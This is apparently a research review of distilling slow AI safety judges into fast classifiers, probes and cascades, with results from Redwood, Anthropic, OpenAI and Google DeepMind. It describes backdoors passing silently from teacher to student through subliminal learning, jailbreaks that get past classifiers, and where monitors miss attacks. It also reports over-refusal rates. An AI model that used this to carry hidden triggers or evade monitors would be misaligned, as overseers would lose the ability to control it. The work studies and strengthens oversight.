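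The researchers also tested a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Agreement between student and teacher stayed far below 99%, even when they added artificial images to the training data. They saw the same problem with another architecture, a larger photograph collection and film reviews. Making the student bigger barely helped. They concluded that a key reason was optimisation, because training failed to find a matching student although one existed. Boix-Adserà's theorem on perfect distillation assumes that the algorithm can find such a student, so it doesn't apply to this kind of training.

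When the teacher and student had the same architecture, closer agreement with the teacher also made the student less accurate. A student can be more accurate than its teacher only by disagreeing with it. Such disagreement is welcome in an ordinary product, but if the teacher is the specification, developers have no other standard for telling an improvement from an error.

Agreement rates can also mislead, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. If three unrelated models are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate, the second and third must agree on at least 70% of cases, while the first and third can agree on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues therefore recommend distilling a second student from an independent teacher. If both students agree equally well with the original teacher, the first student's agreement comes from general accuracy and not from copying.

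### When the teacher's answers are scarce

A slow model takes a long time to produce each judgement, so its student may have to learn from few of them. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students that differed only in their targets. One student in each pair learned from the correct labels, and the other learned from the teacher's probabilities for every class. The teacher had trained on all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100.

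| Images the student trained on | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 5,000 | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 10,000 | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 20,000 | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 50,000 | 74.4% | 76.5% |

A student trained on 20,000 images with the teacher's probabilities did as well as one trained on 50,000 images with labels. Spreading part of each correct label's probability evenly across the other classes gained at most 0.6 points, so the benefit came from the teacher's particular probabilities. The gains were smaller when the student was trained on only the teacher's top answer, especially with little data. Developers should therefore collect probabilities from a slow judge where they can, not just verdicts.

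Agreement with the teacher still fell short of 100% in every experiment. But the students that gained most in accuracy also gained most in agreement, a closer link than Stanton and colleagues had found using full-sized training sets.

### Uncertainty

Deferral works only if the fast model is unsure about the cases it should defer. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, measured how much one student's answers to a question vary and how much separately trained students differ from each other. The first should match the variation in the teacher's answers, and the second should be close to zero.

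Researchers distilled the language model GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. In the usual procedure, the student trains on one sampled answer to each question. Ten students trained this way gave noticeably less varied answers than the teacher, so they would appear more certain than it. This happens because one sample doesn't record the teacher's doubt. For example, if a slow judge rejects a risky action in three attempts out of ten, a single attempt will probably add only "acceptable" to the training data.

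Other results in the same work are more reassuring. Twenty students with identical starting weights and identical teacher answers varied very slightly more than their teacher. Small classifiers trained only on the teacher's top label for each case were about as uncertain as the teacher on several standard datasets. Developers therefore need to measure the risk of overconfidence, which may depend on the task.

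DistilGPT2 was also sensitive to its initial weights. Adding a little noise to them made students differ more from each other and resemble the teacher less, so a good test result for one student is weak evidence about another, even with the same teacher and data.

Training on several teacher answers per question helps. If the answers are independent, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to their number. With five answers, the students' average similarity to the correct answers rose from 0.319 to 0.365, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the invented budget, five judgements per case would raise the training cost from $400,000 to $2 million.

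### Robust teachers with fragile students

A classifier is robust if small, deliberate changes to an image don't change its answer. In adversarial distillation, the student trains on altered images and learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found that more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students across a range of publicly available teachers, though one would expect the reverse.

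Their explanation begins with images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 models using six methods and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong. The smallest architecture failed on 8,979 of the 50,000 images and the largest on 1,559. Larger networks learn most of the images that smaller ones fail on, so most of those images can't be mislabelled. The larger networks apparently use features that the smaller ones can't represent.

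Suppose a slow judge rejects a software change with 99% confidence after tracing data through ten files, while the fast judge receives only the edited lines. The fast judge can match that confidence only by memorising an incidental feature of the example, such as an unusual variable name, which an attacker could later exploit.

Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network. Most training images contain a feature u that the student can use, and a few contain a feature v that it can't. Training goes as follows:

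1. The student learns u, whichever teacher it has.
2. Its errors on images with u shrink, so those images stop influencing training.
3. On images with v, a confident teacher keeps pushing the student towards a firm answer, and the student fits the random noise in those images.
4. An attacker adds similar noise to a new image and overrides u.

With the confident teacher, the student's error rate under attack is at least about half, even on new images that contain u. If the teacher is unsure about images with v, the push disappears and the error rate approaches zero.

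They also compared two real teachers, one with nearly certain predictions on the hard images and one with very uncertain predictions. The table gives averages over five distillation methods.

| | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student's ordinary accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Student's accuracy under strong attack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from its peak during training | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

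These teachers also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate confidence. It is more convincing alongside the wider survey, in which a teacher's uncertainty on hard images predicted its student's robustness well. Developers can find those images with a single reference model and check a teacher's uncertainty on them before using it.

For an overseer, this suggests softening the slow model's verdicts on cases the fast model can't learn, then deferring those cases at runtime. Confidently labelling them all "reject" could also make the fast model memorise their accidental details, even though it looks safer.

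### Students that a verifier can check

A network can resist every known attack and still be too hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used such networks as teachers for students that a verifier could handle. The table shows one teacher and its student, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range.

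| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Correct under strong attack | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Proved correct for every allowed change | 1.2% | 64.4% |

The last row covers the first 500 test images, with at most 600 seconds of verification per image. The attack results show that the teacher's 1.2% mostly reflects the verifier's limits.

Each certificate proves that the student gives one test image, and every image in the small box around it, the label that people assigned to the test image. It doesn't prove that the student agrees with the teacher, because the teacher isn't part of the statement being proved. For a new photograph with no label, a verifier could prove that the student's answer stays the same under small changes, but not that the answer is right.

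De Palma trained the student using interval arithmetic to bound the values in its last hidden layer over the whole box. The training penalty combines these bounds with the result of an actual attack, and pulls the student's values towards the teacher's values for the unaltered image. Most of the student's verifiability comes from training on bounds, not from the teacher. Adding the teacher to the same method raised average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, and ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. When the allowed change was four times as large, the teacher made almost no difference to certified accuracy.

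This technique could still help Christiano's proposal if developers applied the bound to the difference between the fast and slow scores. Lamb and colleagues' faithful distillation is closer to this because it bounds disagreement directly.

### What verifiable on-policy distillation verifies

"Verifiable" has a much weaker meaning in the work of Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's text word by word. If p_S(a) and p_T(a) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for word a, the usual loss at each position is

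Σ p_S(a) log(p_S(a)/p_T(a)), summed over all possible words.

This loss is usefully asymmetric, because it penalizes the student more for doing what the teacher would avoid than for avoiding what the teacher might do. Suppose the teacher gives a dangerous command a probability of 0.1% and the student gives it 10%. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the loss is about 0.37. With the probabilities reversed, it is only 0.10. But the loss is only an average over text the student happens to write.

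Shi and colleagues add an automatic checker for mathematics problems. For each problem, the student writes four solutions and the checker marks the answers right or wrong. The method then calculates the correlation c between these marks and how strongly the teacher prefers each solution, compared with the student's original version, p_ref. The student's new target is proportional to

p_T^(1 + λc) × p_ref^(−λc),

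where λ is 0.25. If the teacher tends to prefer correct solutions, c is positive and the target moves beyond the teacher, further from the original student. If the teacher prefers wrong ones, the target moves back.

The checker verifies the results of sampled solutions during training. It doesn't check whether the student is safe or agrees with the teacher, and it doesn't certify the finished model. In about 65% of cases, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so the method couldn't calculate a correlation and used a fixed setting instead.

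Across eight mathematics benchmarks, a student the same size as its teacher averaged 66.4%, compared with 64.7% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 64.2% for the teacher. A smaller student improved from 50.9% to 53.3%. The answer key makes it possible to reward the student for departing from the teacher in useful ways.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also learn things that its developers never meant to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on these numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal, even though the numbers contain no reference to cats. Cloud and colleagues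 found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

They attributed the transfer to shared starting weights. If teacher and student begin as the same network, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its other behaviour toward the teacher's. They saw no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared start is necessary, because the student must connect the same number patterns to the same preference.

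*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many small language models on filtered number sequences from teachers given a preference for a target animal. It compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and how much the probability typically rose among those students.

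| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

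Even the lower percentages are far above chance, but a student from the same model picked up much more, so using a different starting model offers some protection. That protection may disappear in on-policy distillation, where Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger between matching models. They also saw transfer when they trained all of a student's weights, although other researchers had attributed the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights to save compute.

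Filtering the data is difficult because the signal can be spread thinly across it. In the Pythia models, numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's kept 40–92% of the effect, even though their order carried no information. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing one direction in the teacher's internal activity from the training data prevents the transfer. To use this method, developers would presumably have to know which trait they were looking for.

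If the slow model is trustworthy, most of this is harmless. A safety judge that inherits a fondness for cats can still be a good safety judge, and useful habits may pass to the student in the same way. The danger arises when developers wrongly believe the slow model is trustworthy. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that researchers have also transferred backdoors this way. Suppose a slow judge approves any software change that contains a secret phrase. Developers could inspect all 200,000 training verdicts, find neither the phrase nor a wrong answer, and still produce a fast judge with the same backdoor. Neither comparing the two judges nor proving one-sided safety would expose the backdoor, because the slow judge approves those changes too.

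Most of the detailed measurements concern harmless preferences in small models, so they don't show how often a dangerous trait would spread. But they give developers a reason to test the fast model against people's judgements as well as the slow model's. Using the teacher's full probabilities made Lanzillotta and colleagues' students more accurate, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments it also passed on preferences more consistently and with less training.

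### Reporting what distillation loses

Developers often call distillation a success when the student matches its teacher's score on a main benchmark. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that this standard is too narrow. Training matches only some of the teacher's outputs on some inputs, so a student with a good score may not have kept the teacher's caution, calibration or resistance to attack.

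Wang proposes measuring the average difference between teacher and student on each ability that matters, using cases chosen to test that ability. Developers would publish the results in a Distillation Loss Statement, along with the student's intended use, any relevant abilities they didn't measure, and their reasons for accepting the losses. For a fast judge of software changes, they might report 99% agreement on ordinary changes, give a separate result for disguised attacks, and state that they didn't test it on rare programming languages.

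Wang accepts that such testing costs money and that simple, low-risk uses need only a short statement. Some differences from the teacher are improvements, as with Shi and colleagues' mathematics student. Developers who can't inspect a teacher's internals can still compare its behaviour with the student's.

The robustness results strongly support the proposal. Lee and Chung's two groups of students differed by less than one point in ordinary accuracy but by ten points under attack. Wang also cites a study of distilled code models that rewrote programs without changing what they do. This revealed disagreements in up to 62% of cases, which accuracy scores had not shown. For the collision-avoidance networks, a high overall agreement rate would have hidden frequent errors where a turn was needed.

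But a list of losses would miss an inherited backdoor, because the student gains it. Wang's categories include private data that a student memorises through its teacher, but not hidden preferences or triggers. A useful statement would therefore also specify the teacher's base model, whether the student shares it, and any tests for unwanted traits.

Wang's measure is also an average, so a tiny reported loss could consist entirely of dangerous approvals. A statement for a fast judge should therefore list misses and false alarms separately and give the number of unacceptable outputs in the test.

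## Fast safety classifiers trained from slow language-model judges

AI companies already run fast classifiers on live traffic, and some publish the classifiers' misses and false alarms. Developers train a small classifier on judgements that people or a large language model made slowly in advance. The classifier then labels a request or an answer as acceptable or unacceptable almost instantly. Of the methods in use, this is the closest to Christiano's proposal, except that developers test the classifier instead of verifying it.

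### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research's 2022 project started from almost the same premise as Christiano's. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* assumes that an oversight process can judge any example during training but is too slow or expensive to judge every one in deployment. Daniel Ziegler told AXRP that Redwood used human judges, even for a task as simple as spotting injuries in fan fiction, because researchers with an automatic check might be tempted to query it far more often than they could query a real overseer. Shah had the same worry about verification.

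Contractors labelled the story excerpts, and Redwood trained a language model with about 300 million parameters on 166,210 of them, counting "unsure" labels as injuries. Redwood could not use certificates because it had deliberately chosen a kind of failure that nobody could define formally.

Most of the classifier's reliability came from a very cautious threshold. The classifier rejected a sentence if it estimated even a 0.2% chance of an injury, and so wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This had little effect on quality, because the generator could produce new sentences until one passed. Human raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

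The filter reduced the injury rate on ordinary prompts from 2.4% to 0.003%, but the lower figure is estimated from only two misses among 2,447 injurious test sentences, so the classifier's true miss rate could be three times as high as the measured 0.08%. Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack but did not measurably improve its reliability on ordinary prompts, where the final version also missed two of the 2,447 sentences.

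Redwood later called the tone of its first announcement too positive. Its goal was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, but the classifier still failed on randomly chosen prompts. After publication, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write an unmistakably violent passage that the classifier rated as safe. Further tests showed that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50%, it rated more than 99% of a held-out set of these examples as safe, although most described injuries.

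Among other explanations, Redwood said that its models were small, that many of its adversarial examples were borderline cases, and that it retrained only once while collecting examples from its strongest attack. It therefore didn't regard the project as good evidence that adversarial training can't work. The task also made accidental failures easy, because a classifier that misunderstood a sentence could let an injury through.

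### Training from a written constitution

Anthropic uses classifiers to guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains them without asking people to label each case. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict advice on acquiring certain chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers for each category, and further steps translate and paraphrase them. Each example takes its label from the category it was written for.

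*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available classifier of this type and calls the classifier's constitution "the source of truth". The developers fix the constitution before they generate any data, and the data include harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. But a written constitution isn't a specification in Christiano's sense, because it must be interpreted before it yields a verdict on a particular input. In this case, a language model interprets it while writing the examples. If the model misinterprets a rule, the classifier will probably learn the same error, and a test set generated by the same process may not reveal it.

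Sharma and colleagues first trained a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it was guarding. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it in search of a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets forbidden answers to most questions in a field. Nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

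A later version used classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a longer list of permitted content. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new processor, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model.

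The trained classifiers also blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a judge from written instructions alone. Specialized training can therefore matter more than size, although larger classifiers resisted attacks better than smaller ones trained in the same way.

The best attempts against the prototype mostly exploited the automatic grading of answers instead of defeating the classifiers. One report that looked like a complete success came from an error in the deployment software. Proving something about the classifiers would not have revealed either problem.

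### A slow judge that reads the policy

OpenAI trains conventional classifiers on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is not given the policy text and learns the policy only indirectly, from the labels. Developers have to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, a language model, avoids this by reading the policy together with the content and reasoning about how the policy applies. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, so the experts' judgement went into a slow model instead of a fast one. In some launches, this reasoning used up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI also released two similar downloadable models, called gpt-oss-safeguard.

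OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a model judges each text under several policies and succeeds only if it matches every reference label. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of texts, the two open models on 46.3% and 43.6%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5 on 43.2%.

For two public test sets, OpenAI gives only F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number. Safety Reasoner scored 82.8% and 81.3%, and the open models came within about two points of it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports 84% on one test set for the misuse monitor on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent.

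OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Like Anthropic's comparison, this is a reason not to assume that the slow judge is more reliable.

### Probes that read a model's activations

Even a small language model needs a lot of computation if it has to read all traffic. A linear probe needs far less because it reuses the activations (internal numbers) that the guarded model already computes. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's 2025 work, gives an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

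Anthropic distilled its probe from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier scored each exchange, and the probe learned to predict that score from Sonnet 4's activations. Training on these scores worked about as well as training on plain labels from the constitution. Lanzillotta and colleagues had found that student models gained most from a teacher's probabilities when data were scarce, but Anthropic had plenty of data. The probe used about a quarter of it, and using more didn't improve the probe.

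Each training label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for finding nothing wrong with the harmless opening of a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_k/τ), summed over all tokens k,

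where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ is set to 1. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, each token in the later passage counts about 400 times as much. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges got past the probe.

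*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions. The table compares two of the probes with Gemini models that judged the same requests using written instructions.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
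|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Misses on attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Misses on attacks over several turns | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Misses on automated attacks | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

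The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. It does as well as Flash on short attacks but misses about twice as many multi-turn and automated attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, but their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

The averaging probe, trained only on shorter prompts, missed about one in seven short attacks but nearly all attacks in very long prompts. Testing it only on short attacks would not have revealed this failure. Training a different probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe was also trained only on shorter prompts, but it handles long ones better than the averaging probe because it scores each stretch of ten tokens separately and takes the highest score.

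When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds, they weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the miss rate. One-sided safety, which forbids misses and ignores false alarms, has the opposite priority. Their choice makes sense for a service where attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 50 million daily requests in the invented budget is an attack. At its error rates for short requests, the selected probe would catch about 4,600 of the 5,000 attacks but also flag 350,000 harmless requests. If the service refused everything the probe flagged, it would turn away about 77 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

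### Cascades

Developers can reduce this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every request and passes only some to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. The probe accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, rejects those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That figure presumably applies to a different setting or to shorter requests, because sending Flash 8% of requests of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them.

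*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the idea within a single probe, which starts with a simple weighted sum and adds more complex terms only if the result is uncertain. This was often about as accurate as computing every term, and it used little more computation than a linear probe.

Anthropic's first cascade had two language models. The first model used a third as much compute per case as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic, so the first model accounted for 77% of the total compute. Replacing the first model with a probe removed most of that compute. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the test questions.

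| Anthropic system | Relative cost | Serious failures found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

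The cost savings are clear, but the evidence that the last system is safer than the first is weaker than it looks in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but about 12% of the time there would be one or none by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

The final system ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed 5.5% of cases to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and about one in 110 of those ended in a refusal. *Exstill* reports that the system's overhead was roughly 1% of compute.

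The system's final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the more compute-intensive classifier, so a confident probe score can outweigh the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier are more independent of each other than those of two language-model classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

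Christiano's slow model was affordable because it worked only in training. A cascade brings the slow judge back at runtime for a fraction of cases. Let m₁ be the share of attacks that the first stage lets through without referring them, and m₂ the share that the second stage misses among those it receives. If the first stage only accepts cases or passes them on, the whole system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂.

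With m₁ = 2% and m₂ = 5%, the total is 6.9%. The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. If the averaging probe were the first stage, at the threshold used in the table, 99% of the attacks in very long prompts would never reach the second stage.

This division of labour makes verification easier, because a verifier would only have to show that the first stage never clears anything the slow judge would reject. The first stage could still refer many harmless cases, so it can have more false alarms than a judge that refuses every case it flags. The published accounts of these systems don't include a proof that the first stage meets this condition.

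The second stages are also far faster, and use far less compute, than the overseer Christiano had in mind. Cascades make it practical to use a judge that needs a moderate amount of compute, but not one that takes two minutes and thousands of model calls.

OpenAI also runs small, fast classifiers before Safety Reasoner for topics such as biology and self-harm. It sometimes lets a conversation continue while Safety Reasoner runs, then intervenes if necessary. This avoids the delay but doesn't help if the first action does irreversible damage. For its Astra models, OpenAI monitors all tool use for signs of misalignment, which *Exstill* says uses a significant amount of compute.

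### A distilled verifier for terminal agents

A terminal agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A bad command can spoil everything that follows, so it is worth checking commands before they run. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a small model, TMAX-9B, propose eight possible actions at each step. A second model, called the verifier, then chose one without running any of them. The verifier is a learned judge, so its choice does not prove that an action is correct.

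With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 50.0% when it ran its first proposal. To avoid the cost of using Sol at every step, Kang and colleagues collected 117,000 of its comparisons between pairs of actions and trained a copy of TMAX-9B to reproduce Sol's reasoning, scores and choices.

| | TMAX-9B as verifier | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
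| Agreement with Sol on pairs of actions | 59.0% | 74.6% |
| Agreement with Sol on the best of eight actions | 38.5% | 57.8% |
| Tasks completed | 54.8% | 57.1% |

Agreement on the best action is lower because each action is compared with seven others, and one different verdict can change the winner. Task success rose much less than agreement, with distillation closing less than a fifth of the gap between the small verifier and Sol. However, Sol compared all eight actions at once instead of in pairs.

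The distilled verifier also agreed with Sol less as tasks went on. It chose the same action 68.1% of the time in the first four steps, but 54.1% in steps 17 to 32. When another OpenAI model reviewed the disagreements, about two-thirds of the distilled verifier's clear errors were about what a command would do or whether it could run. Both depend on everything the agent has already changed, which may be why later steps are harder.

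The student doesn't always need to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. A student trained to give only its choice made the whole process 24% cheaper and completed more tasks. With a smaller and a larger model, however, verifiers that gave only their choice did worse than those that reasoned.

Agreement with Sol doesn't prove that an action was right. These results also don't measure how well a safety judge could be distilled, because Sol was judging which action would be most useful. But a safety judge for agents would face the same difficulty, since whether a command is dangerous often depends on what the agent has done before.

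### What the tests can guarantee

A test on randomly chosen cases, such as Redwood's on ordinary prompts, can support only a guarantee about how well a classifier matches the judges' labels on average. It can't show that the classifier will catch every attack.

Tests by paid attackers don't support even an average-case guarantee against attackers in general, because they only show what particular people found with a certain amount of time and money. Someone with more skill or better tools may do better. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got past the cascade of two language models and produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

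Live traffic gives a good estimate of how often a system refuses requests, which sets an upper limit on its false alarms. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of queries, so it can't have wrongly refused more than that. But estimating the miss rate from live traffic requires checking requests that the system allowed, and by the rule of three, very rare misses could take millions of checks to find.

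Even a perfect classifier protects only the traffic it screens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.
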